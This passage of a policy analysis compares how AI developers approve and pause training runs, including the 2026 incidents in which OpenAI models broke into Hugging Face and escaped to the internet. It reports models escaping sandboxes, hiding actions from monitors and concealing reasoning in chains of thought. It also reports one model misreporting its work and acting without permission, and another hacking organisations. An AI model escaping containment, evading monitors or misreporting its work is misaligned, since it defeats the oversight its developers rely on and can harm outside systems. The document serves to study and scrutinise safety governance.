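OpenAI partly addresses this. It recommends attacking every service a model could reach during training, and people may use dissent reports to raise hazards that the team missed. A good sandbox also protects against some surprises, because it contains a model whatever its reason for trying to leave. But it doesn't stop a model inside it from learning to hide its reasoning.

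Researchers are still debating how to apply safety cases to AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate "nascent" and sets out to rethink the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. It describes a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI wants to use safety cases for training, where the argument is harder to make because the system changes as it trains, so evidence about one checkpoint may not apply to a later one.

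A company could deal with this by approving only a short stretch of training at a time, as in the invented example, and requiring new evidence before approving the next. Because an RL run may barely change effective compute, a limit based on the number of training steps or on results from regular tests would probably work better than one based on effective compute.

OpenAI concedes it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody planned. Zvi thinks fully carrying out the guidelines would greatly improve on current practice, but he does not think it would amount to an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

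### How much is in force

OpenAI's public statements describe some of these practices as current, some as partly introduced and some only as goals.

| Practice | What OpenAI has said about it |
|---|---|
| Monitoring RL runs that use tools, with a pause if staff cannot clear a serious alert | In use by August 2026, for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model |
| Documentation, dissent reports and three vetoes | OpenAI had begun to introduce them by late September and expected to revise them |
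| Safety cases as rigorous as those in other industries | An "aspirational north star" |
| A written framework for these practices | Still in preparation in September |
| Safety review before a model moves to its next stage | Required, according to OpenAI's account of 18 November |

OpenAI presented the September guidelines partly as advice to all developers and invited feedback on them, so they are weaker than a rule about its own conduct. Its language was firmer by November, when it wrote that it had "introduced new processes such as safety cases" and that its requirements were slowing releases. Most likely, teams now write documents they call safety cases, but OpenAI is not claiming that these meet the standard it is aiming for. OpenAI does not appear to have published a completed safety case for any training run, so outsiders cannot judge how close these documents come to that standard.

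The stage reviews that OpenAI described in November come later in a model's development than the September procedure. A model might need separate approvals for several RL runs before its first stage review.

Approval to train should count for little in that later review. OpenAI wrote in November that it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, because it is less certain at that stage that a model is aligned. Once employees use the model for practical work, they give it access to more systems, and the company has to rely more on the model's own behaviour. A team that justified an RL run mainly by the strength of its sandbox would need a largely new argument before letting colleagues use the model outside it.

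## How do Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and others approve training runs?

Once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, Google DeepMind's scaling policy allows further development mainly on the condition that the model's weights are secure. The policy gives no one a veto over a training run, whereas OpenAI has begun to give someone a veto over RL runs. Meta and xAI make continued development depend on broader safety conditions, but both describe their pre-release checks in much more detail.

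### Google DeepMind's framework since 2024

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024 and has revised it at least three times. The latest version on its website in late July 2026 was 3.1, from 17 April.

The framework centers on critical capability levels, the company's name for its most serious capability thresholds. A model at one of these levels could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. The first version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents. That version also included the sixfold testing interval.

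*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found that the September 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's framework made several capability levels less precise. The earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of dangerous acceleration, while the revision referred only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The revision also let the company consider competitors' models when judging how much risk a deployment would add.

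Google DeepMind (2025) said the same revision "sharpened" its definitions to identify the most critical threats. The older wording was more useful to anyone checking a decision, because people can measure whether progress has doubled, but the company decides for itself what counts as "substantially".

In April 2026, the company added a lower tier of tracked capability levels for significant but not severe harm. One of these levels covers models that might be able to evade basic oversight and undermine human control.

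### What the levels trigger

Google DeepMind uses "early warning evaluations", which test for particular dangerous abilities, to judge how close a model is to each critical level. It sets alert thresholds slightly below those levels. When a model crosses a threshold, staff assess the danger and prepare a response plan, which can also cover later models. This plan is the part of the process most likely to affect a future run, but the company does not require staff to finish it before training the next model.

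Google DeepMind's full assessment is due before a new model's first external deployment. If staff later train the model further, they check afterwards whether its abilities have grown enough to need another assessment. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also says that its risk process is applied to checkpoints throughout development "as appropriate", without a fixed schedule.

A model that reaches a level needs secure weights and other safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or monitoring what it does. Secure weights and the other safeguards are required at different times.

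| What the model can do | Recommended security level | When the other safeguards must be adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Help cause severe harm through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation | 2+ | Before external deployment |
| Has been used to make AI progress substantially faster | 3 | Before external or high-risk internal deployment |
| Automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at similar cost | 4 | Before external or high-risk internal deployment |
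| Possibly undermine human control (tracked level) | None specified | Before external or high-risk internal deployment |

The security levels follow RAND's scale, and level 2+ adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. High-risk internal deployment means letting staff use a model for work, such as automating AI research or building the company's security systems, that could enable a severe threat.

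Google DeepMind says that the other safeguards are not required for "further development". Suppose tests after an RL run show that a model has reached the cyberattack level. The company would only have to be satisfied with the security of the model's weights to put it through another RL run, but would also need adequate safeguards, a safety case and approval from an internal governance body to release it.

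This is reasonable for misuse, because outsiders can't ask an unreleased model to help with an attack. It is less reasonable for a model that misbehaves on its own. During an RL run, a model may already have tools even though no employee is using it for practical work, so the run does not seem to count as internal deployment. Google DeepMind points out that strong security also helps stop a model from copying its own weights out of the company. But a model can break into someone else's computers without copying its weights, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face.

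The security condition is also flexible. Google DeepMind can accept less than the recommended level if its security matches what developers apply to similar models, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It recommends level 4 for models that can automate AI research, but stresses that the whole field would have to adopt it. If rivals had weak security, the company could cite that to justify continuing to train with weaker security than it recommends.

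The level for accelerating AI research is a lagging indicator, like OpenAI's sign of faster progress, because a model reaches that level only after people have used the model to speed up AI development.

### Google's three councils

In the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind named three councils in its governance process. Two are its own, the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council and the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the third, the Google Trust and Compliance Council, belongs to its parent company. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) The names are joined by "and/or", so one council could presumably handle a matter without the others.

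Their names suggest that the first concentrates on the dangers of very capable AI, the second on the lab's wider responsibilities, and the third on compliance across Google. The names are weak evidence of who decides what. They do not show, for example, whether the AGI Safety Council could refuse a large pretraining run or only advise the people who proposed it.

The September 2025 version replaced all three names with "appropriate governance function". Google DeepMind added a governance section in April 2026, but it is one short paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and names no council. In an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk calls the section "thin" but considers the update an improvement overall.

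Under the April version, the unnamed governance function must find the remaining risk acceptable before the company releases a model that has reached a level or, in some cases, uses it internally for high-risk work. Google DeepMind does not give it the same power over training. The three councils may still make these risk judgments and have considerable influence over large runs, but the framework does not specify whether they see a proposal before a run begins or who would settle a disagreement between them.

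The company does not promise to publish these decisions either. It "aims" to share relevant information with government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

### Meta

Meta is more explicit about what it does before a model exists. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its policy, staff outline each frontier model's expected abilities, intended uses and computing needs. They then identify and test comparable models to anticipate the new model's risks. This resembles the training risk assessment that Shevlane and colleagues proposed in 2023, except that Meta does not require anyone to approve the forecast before training begins. Findings at any stage can prompt a discussion with senior decision-makers.

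The policy also sets a condition on development. If tests indicate that a model would substantially contribute to a catastrophic threat, Meta "would deploy or develop" it once safeguards are "defined, implemented, and validated". This goes further than Google DeepMind's rule, which applies only security safeguards to further development. Meta has also widened its rule, which used to cover only models that would "uniquely enable" a threat, as Stelling and colleagues noted. Under the old wording, Meta could have continued with a dangerous model if a rival's model could do the same damage.

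At Meta, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, who reports to that officer, decide how dangerous a model is, based on tests done before staff add safety measures. Either of them can then ask for more testing, require better safeguards or approve deployment, although Meta writes in another passage that deployment needs the chief AI officer's approval. Meta does not mention a similar approval for starting training.

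Meta seems to stop and assess its progress before larger training runs. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta called Muse Spark, the model it launched in April 2026, the first step on a "scaling ladder", in which it uses each generation to validate the last before training larger models. Meta presented this as a way to get reliable gains from its computing power, not as a safety review. A safety review would fit well at this point, though, because researchers will have just studied the smaller model closely.

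Meta promises a preparedness report for releases, with its test results and its reasons for deploying the model. Meta says it followed the new framework when testing Muse Spark before deployment.

### xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's company and the developer of Grok, promises on paper to make development itself depend on safety. Under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, the company will "only proceed with the development", sale or use of a model if it finds the risks acceptable. METR had found conditions only for halting deployment in xAI's policy six months earlier.

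The new wording seems to come from EU regulation. xAI cites the EU's code of practice for some of its terms, and "making available on the market" is a phrase from EU product law. xAI may have adopted the rule mainly to comply with the code, without giving its researchers a new decision to make.

xAI's timetable for risk assessments gives some support to this reading. The company will do a full assessment at least once a year, and smaller ones at "appropriate trigger points". Its examples include the release of an updated model, a serious incident, a riskier use of the model inside the company's systems, and a reason to doubt an earlier judgement, but not the start of a large training run. xAI also describes its evaluations as a precondition for public release, and it doesn't say in its rules for accepting risk who makes the decision.

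### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft published a new edition of its *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2026. (OpenAI later used the same title for one of its own documents.) Microsoft wants to identify highly capable models before the relevant risks emerge, and expects to revise the framework significantly. The previous edition included a condition for halting development.

Stelling and colleagues credited only Microsoft with clearly designating people responsible for its risks. Microsoft delegates this authority to senior executives. It also promised to re-evaluate models at least every six months, though several RL runs could take place between evaluations. Its framework is subject to independent internal audit.

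METR found that Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* could halt only deployment. The framework requires the testing team to report any model that exceeds a critical threshold to the senior vice president for the model development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. This ensures that people outside the development team hear about the result, but only after an existing model has been tested, and one of the recipients is responsible for the team that built it.

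### Chinese developers

Stelling and colleagues found that Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published a frontier safety framework. Neither had signed the commitments that many developers made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which included publishing a framework. Three other Chinese developers, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, had signed but not published one. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, listed frameworks for five Western developers but none for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI).

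Any of these companies may have published rules since. They may also review large runs privately, but without a published framework, outsiders have no commitments to check the companies' actions against. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to DeepSeek, xAI and the French company Mistral. Those grades cover many safety practices and are weak evidence of how a company approves training.

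### How researchers scored go/no-go rules

Stelling and colleagues, most of them from SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. One criterion was whether the company "has defined protocols for how to make go/no-go decisions". A framework scored 10 percent if it barely acknowledged the criterion, 50 percent if it addressed it moderately with important gaps, and 75 percent if it addressed it well with minor gaps.

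| Score for go/no-go protocols | Companies |
|---|---|
| 75% | Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 50% | Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA |
| 10% | Cohere, xAI |

These scores are much higher than the overall median of 18 percent, but they are poor evidence that the companies have an approval step for training runs. The researchers attribute the 75 percent scores to clear criteria for when a model may be deployed, including who decides and on what basis. OpenAI received one of those scores even though its framework lists no decision to begin a training run.

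Another criterion, more relevant to training, is whether a company will pause development if it can't achieve the required safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored highest, at 50 percent. Amazon, G42, Magic, Microsoft and NVIDIA each scored 25 percent, Google DeepMind and Naver scored 10 percent, and Cohere scored zero.

Reviewers have judged xAI's policy differently. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI credit for saying that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", which sounds more like a response to an incident than a rule about training. METR looked for commitments to stop if a worrying ability emerges before the safeguards are ready, and credited Google DeepMind, but not xAI, with making one.

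The researchers also warn that they assessed companies' documents, not their conduct. A company could score badly because its strong procedures are private, or score well despite breaking its promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite having promised to share evaluation results. The scores measure whether a procedure exists on paper, not its quality, so a company could earn credit for a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model.

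Two further limitations affect particular companies' scores. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, and G42 came third overall. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also replaced the framework versions the researchers scored. Anthropic's score of 50 percent for pausing development was based on a commitment it has since dropped.

### The main developers compared

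This table covers published rules and companies' statements about their procedures. The rows for Microsoft and Amazon rely mainly on the comparisons by METR and by Stelling and colleagues, which leave several points unclear.

| Developer | Start of training | During training | Before internal deployment | Before release | Who decides | Is the decision published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delay required in two situations, for highly capable models | Same two situations | Review; trial 14-day wait before use in capabilities research | Same two situations, plus published risk analysis | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | In periodic Risk Reports, not for each run |
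| OpenAI | Extra safeguards if it forecasts a Critical model; unclear whether the RL procedure applies | Halt at Critical level; documentation and vetoes being introduced for RL | Safety review | Safeguards for High and Critical models | Chief executive or delegate; three leaders can veto an RL run | For major releases; no completed safety case for training |
| Google DeepMind | No specific rule | Adequate security once a model reaches a level | Safeguards for some high-risk uses | Safeguards and approval once a model reaches a level | Unnamed "governance function" | No commitment to publish |
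| Meta | Forecast of abilities and risks, without a stated approval | Validated safeguards for models that would contribute to a catastrophe | Meta counts internal use as deployment, so approval may apply | Risk assessment and approval | Chief AI officer or director of alignment and risk | For releases, in preparedness reports |
| Microsoft | Unclear | Condition for halting development | Unclear | Condition for halting deployment | Designated senior executives | Promises to publish a model's evaluations and risk rating |
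| Amazon | Unclear | No condition for halting development | Unclear | Condition for halting deployment | Senior leaders receive the results; final decision-maker unclear | Promises documentation for models |
| xAI | Risks must be acceptable, but no check tied to the start | Same general condition; checks "as appropriate" | Same general condition | Evaluations required | Not identified in its rules for accepting risk | Unclear; promises to document results |
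| Alibaba and DeepSeek | No framework found by Stelling and colleagues | None found | None found | None found | Not public | Not public |

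## Which training runs have been delayed or stopped for safety reasons?

Every publicly known case appears to date from 2026. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (RL) on its most advanced models in the summer and again in September. Anthropic paused some of its riskier RL work in the summer, and in November it put off pretraining its next frontier model until January 2027. Nearly everything known about these decisions comes from the two companies.

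| What the company held back | For how long | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL on its latest models meant for deployment | Two weeks in summer 2026 | 18 August, after the pause had ended |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | 18 August, during the hold |
| OpenAI: work with tools on its most capable models | No more than 11 days, until 1 October | Late September, during the pause |
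| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks in summer 2026 | 31 August |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | 30 November |

### OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face intrusion

Immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused inference (running a model to get its output) in its research clusters wherever a frontier model could run code or use tools with a route to the internet. Reinforcement learning depends on inference because the model has to attempt a task before software can grade it. Staff soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the paused jobs one at a time. Some could resume under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

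OpenAI also stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models meant for deployment, and kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. It did not name the people who made either decision when it announced them. Under its Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate has the authority to make such decisions.

OpenAI said it slowed down because of the intrusion and because of preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have Critical cyber abilities. The intrusion seems to have prompted the two-week pause. OpenAI was describing the pause as over by 18 August, so it must have begun by about 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August. The finding about Astra could still have prolonged the hold on the largest run.

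Paused jobs had to meet new conditions before they could resume. A job that ran code written by a model needed a stronger sandbox, and riskier jobs needed multiple network barriers, so that the others would still hold if an attacker defeated one. The largest run also had to wait while staff gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller-scale training and tests.

OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, after adding new safety and security requirements. The announcement did not include results from the smaller runs, so outsiders could not judge how strong the evidence was. On 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, and it did not explain why the largest could go first.

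It is also unclear whether the largest run had begun before the hold. OpenAI called it "planned" in August but wrote in September that the company had "restarted" it. If the run was already under way, reviewers had checkpoints to examine. Otherwise, the hold was a rare case of a company refusing to let an RL run start.

Part of the argument for resuming was that OpenAI now monitored more of its models' work, including their chains of thought. Fortune (2026), reporting on a press briefing of 18 August, cited research showing that a chain of thought does not always reflect a model's real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in their chains of thought. This was sensible, but OpenAI would still need tests to show that it worked.

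OpenAI appears to have judged for itself whether it had met its conditions. It had said on 7 August that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test Astra, but those tests were to measure the model's abilities, not the security of the training clusters. The new safeguards did not stop a model in training at OpenAI from getting onto the internet on 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted. OpenAI has not publicly linked that model to the restarted run.

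### GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating

On 7 August, the possible Critical rating also led OpenAI to pause internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. These included isolated test environments, better protection and encryption for the model's weights, and monitoring whenever Astra acted as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration of its plans to delay the release.

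Axios wrote that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped only part of the work. By 18 August, some Astra training and evaluations met the strictest controls, while a significant number of jobs remained paused. Staff were moving safety and alignment work to the secured systems first.

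OpenAI could argue that this satisfied the rule, since it had specified its controls, stopped whatever did not meet them, and not yet concluded that Astra was Critical. But most people who read "halt" in the framework would probably have expected all development of the model to stop.

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this version than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws while taking the test. In tests led by experts, it also discovered unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

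This is strong evidence about Astra's abilities, even though it comes from the model's developer. OpenAI also tested whether Astra would use those abilities without permission. Staff gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face intrusion, along with a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of tests, while Astra attempted none.

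The difference is large, though Astra may have recognised the test. The result also could not show whether the run that restarted on 28 August was safe. OpenAI wrote that the larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra, and further training could change how those versions behave.

### The September pause

OpenAI stopped the affected run after the September incident. It then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the company's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

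Press accounts disagree about the date of the incident. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, but OpenAI's own report, as IANS describes it, gives 20 September. The later date also fits a statement OpenAI made in October. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The 2 September date is probably a misprint.

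Those 11 days seem to start from the incident. OpenAI decided on the wider pause "subsequently", and IANS reported it on 27 September, so the pause lasted between 4 and 11 days. Pretraining may have continued throughout, since it does not involve tools and OpenAI mentioned only RL and internal inference when it announced what had resumed.

OpenAI's safety case for this training assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The evidence for stopping was that a model had reached the internet, which contradicted the first assumption. The safety case could no longer justify the run, and presumably could not justify other runs behind the same network controls.

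OpenAI set two conditions for resuming training: confirming that it had closed the gap, and doing more red-teaming, in which people or AI agents deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. Teams of its agents then found ways to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had left a few services connected for purposes such as logging and authentication. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of them.

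The company patched the software and tightened its network restrictions. According to The Tribune, OpenAI said that none of the routes it found was both easy for agents to use and hidden from its monitors. This is a limited assurance, because OpenAI may still have found routes that were hard to use, or easy ones that its monitors would notice.

OpenAI also barred live internet access during frontier training until it considers its safeguards adequate. The model whose run caused the pause was already supposed to work from an offline copy of the web, so this rule would have changed little about that run's formal restrictions. The improvement is in how well OpenAI now enforces the restriction.

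OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the grading had correctly penalised its behaviour. This appears to be the only publicly known case of a frontier developer abandoning a training run for safety reasons.

No outside group is known to have checked OpenAI's fixes before training resumed. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times. When the two groups announced their findings on 22 October, they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI announced the next day that training had resumed on 1 October, so for three weeks the public had reason to think it was still paused.

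Outside assessors now have a better chance of checking such a decision. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The four groups arrived too late to assess either of the 2026 resumptions.

### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic described its own slowdown in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. A month earlier, the company had disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU.

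Anthropic paused particular environments, so a run could presumably have continued on other tasks. This was a narrower measure than OpenAI's two-week halt, but it may still have been well targeted, since a model is more likely to cause harm while practising cyberattacks than while solving mathematics problems.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also said companies should use the extra time to build serious preventative controls, which he thought were still missing.

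His criticism applies to most of the stops in 2026. The restrictions on Astra are a partial exception, because OpenAI had published the Critical threshold beforehand and outsiders could have predicted that crossing it would slow development. Neither company had published a rule for how long its other pauses should last.

### Anthropic's delayed pretraining run

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. The delay postponed the creation of the weights, so during those weeks nobody could steal them or misuse the model. The other pauses affected models that already existed in some form.

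It is not publicly clear what part the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust played in the decision. The delay seems to have been voluntary, because Anthropic's policy requires a delay in only two situations and the company does not appear to have claimed that either applied.

Anthropic's main stated reason for the delay was to allow time to secure its model weights and improve the quality of its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said that no security incident had occurred and that the company had no credible concern about one.

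According to Mathur, Anthropic is using the time partly to move more than 100 technical employees, including some senior leaders, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already transferred dozens of others to these areas, mostly from the RL, pretraining and inference teams. The company is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own and improving its pretraining data and RL environments.

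The work on pretraining data is a good reason to delay this stage, because engineers cannot easily remove the influence of text a model has already learned from, whereas they can strengthen a monitor during a run.

If the delay lasts exactly six weeks, the original start date was 20 November at the earliest, six weeks before 1 January. Most of the delay would then have come after Amodei announced it. The public could learn of OpenAI's two-week pause only after it ended, but can watch for the end of Anthropic's.

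METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they were a year earlier, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. This gives some support to Amodei's claim that six weeks is substantial. At that rate, a six-week delay would lose about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year ago.

### Doubts about the delay

Delaying a training run does not stop research. Anthropic is evidently still working on better methods, since it plans to move more research into secure clusters and now reviews significant algorithmic advances before using them in training. If small experiments produce a better design by January, Anthropic could train a more capable model than it would have in November and recover some of the lost time.

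The transfer of staff is the best answer to this objection. With fewer people, the RL and pretraining teams cannot run as many experiments, and losing senior leaders probably slows them further. But outsiders cannot estimate how much the research has slowed without knowing how many people remain.

Anthropic has not published the standard it must meet before training. If the run begins in January, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the company met a demanding standard or simply kept to its planned date. A delay past January would be more informative, because it would show that Anthropic was willing to miss a date it had announced.

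Anthropic could make either outcome easier to check by publishing a specific condition, such as reaching a particular level on RAND's security scale, as confirmed by an outside auditor. Amodei says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, who may be able to judge whether it is ready, but he has not said that they must approve the run.

The announcement also came soon after Anthropic's stock market listing, which raised $81 billion. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei published the essay, so shareholders did not immediately lose money over the company's caution. A sceptic could see the delay as good publicity for a newly listed company that presents itself as the careful developer. But one day's trading is weak evidence of this, because share prices move for many reasons and Amodei discussed much more than the delay.

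Amodei answers that the company is giving up something valuable in a close race. He also writes that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The listing makes his denial that an incident prompted the delay somewhat more credible, since the head of a listed company can face legal action for misleading investors. The delay could still have had an ordinary technical cause, such as data or chips that were not ready. No public evidence points to one, but outsiders would probably not know.

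### Models held back after training

There seems to be no earlier public case of a company postponing the start of pretraining for safety reasons. Companies rarely announce when a run is due to begin, so some may have postponed one privately.

Earlier safety delays are easier to find for model releases than for training runs. In February 2025, shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that the model might help someone make biological weapons. He delayed the launch so that they could test the model properly, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg. At the time, rivals were preparing their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion.

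After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei later called the decision painful. This delay is in some ways better documented than the training pauses of 2026, because Bloomberg reported who raised the concern, who made the decision and what the tests found.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks quoted by Zvi, that the model had regressed from GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

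Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra for staying within its authorised scope, but the next version did worse at this. Good behaviour in one version may not persist through the next round of training. This matters for any company that argues a model will be safe to train because its predecessor behaved well.

OpenAI said the September pause did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the decision about that model normal business, since the model would not have been good for users. That is plausible, because customers have little use for a model that misreports its own work. But by 18 November, OpenAI was citing the model, along with its training pauses, as an example of pacing development to meet its safety standards.

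OpenAI protected customers from the model's faults by dropping the release, but the weights remained on its servers. The company also hoped to put the same base model through more RL, so it still had to decide whether further training would be safe.

Zvi suggested at the time that Anthropic, which he thought had the strongest models, could hold back its own next major release until the end of the year. Two months later, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The scope of that pause is unclear, because Anthropic had continued to update its top models in recent months. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" to both internal and commercial launches.

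## Where were reviews reportedly skipped, rushed or shaped by a schedule?

Most public reports of skipped or rushed safety reviews concern the testing and release of already-trained models. None of the best-known reports describes a company starting a large training run without a review that its rules required. This is only weak evidence that companies handle training decisions well, because few of their rules have required a review before a run starts, and journalists usually have no public start date to compare with the test schedule.

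Most of the cases also involve OpenAI. Its current and former staff seem to have talked to the press more than those of its rivals, so the list may exaggerate the difference between the companies.

| Case | Decision affected | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Release | Press investigation; Microsoft confirmed that it used GPT-4 |
| Claim that a model could bypass an OpenAI safety board | Release | Sworn testimony from a former executive |
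| Late and incomplete tests at Anthropic, disclosed in 2024 | Continuing to train, and release | The company's own admission |
| One week of tests for GPT-4o, 2024 | Release | Three unnamed people; an OpenAI representative confirmed the week |
| Shorter tests at OpenAI, 2025 | Release | Unnamed testers and researchers |
| Warnings about monitoring at OpenAI, 2026 | Testing before release | Two unnamed employees and internal messages |
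| "Sprints" between launches at OpenAI, 2026 | Release | Essay by a named former employee |

### Anthropic's late tests

Of these cases, the lapses Anthropic admitted in October 2024 come closest to involving a check that decides whether training can proceed. The company's first policy made continuing a training run depend on regular tests, but it left some of those tests incomplete and finished one round three days late.

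A three-day delay would usually matter little. If a run had taken 90 days to reach its next test, three more days at the same pace would add about 3 percent to the computation, and the policy's safety buffer was meant to leave a much larger margin. But Anthropic had not properly established that buffer in one area of risk, so nobody could be sure that even a short delay was safe there.

Anthropic's admission is credible because a company has little reason to invent its own failures. But Anthropic chose what to disclose and judged for itself that the risk was minimal. Companies that have disclosed nothing similar may have followed their rules better, or their rules may have been too vague to break. Under Anthropic's looser rule of October 2024, for example, it would be hard to show that a test was three days late.

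### GPT-4 and the Deployment Safety Board

The earliest case concerns the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI. Before the 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft told the UK government that the two companies had established the board's processes in 2021 and had also agreed on capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment" (Microsoft, 2023). The review included finding out what the model could do.

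In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The article summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and the users did not know which model they were using. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 publicly until March 2023.

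Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI board member, reportedly heard about the test informally after a board meeting. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it during the meeting. He may not have known about it, because Madhyamam also reports that nobody had told OpenAI's leadership at the time. If so, the advice against the test presumably came from less senior staff.

The investigation drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents, but the strongest evidence is that Microsoft changed its account. Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, and the company later confirmed that they had. In 2023, another spokesperson had told Semafor that Microsoft began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 "based on earlier models". That could be true of the 2020 tests, but it leaves out what happened two years later.

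Microsoft confirmed which model it used, but that does not show whether the test needed approval. Microsoft's 2023 description of the review said it covered downstream deployment, which would naturally include adding a model to a public search engine. The company could still argue that a limited trial was not a release, and the rule may have been less clear in 2022. Either way, Microsoft evidently had enough access to the model to offer it to the public without waiting for the board it had helped to create.

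Former colleagues have also accused Altman of misleading the people responsible for oversight at OpenAI. Helen Toner, who was on the board that dismissed him in November 2023, said he had withheld information from directors for years, misrepresented events and sometimes lied, according to Fortune (2024). For example, she said directors learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. That example does not show that anyone skipped a safety review.

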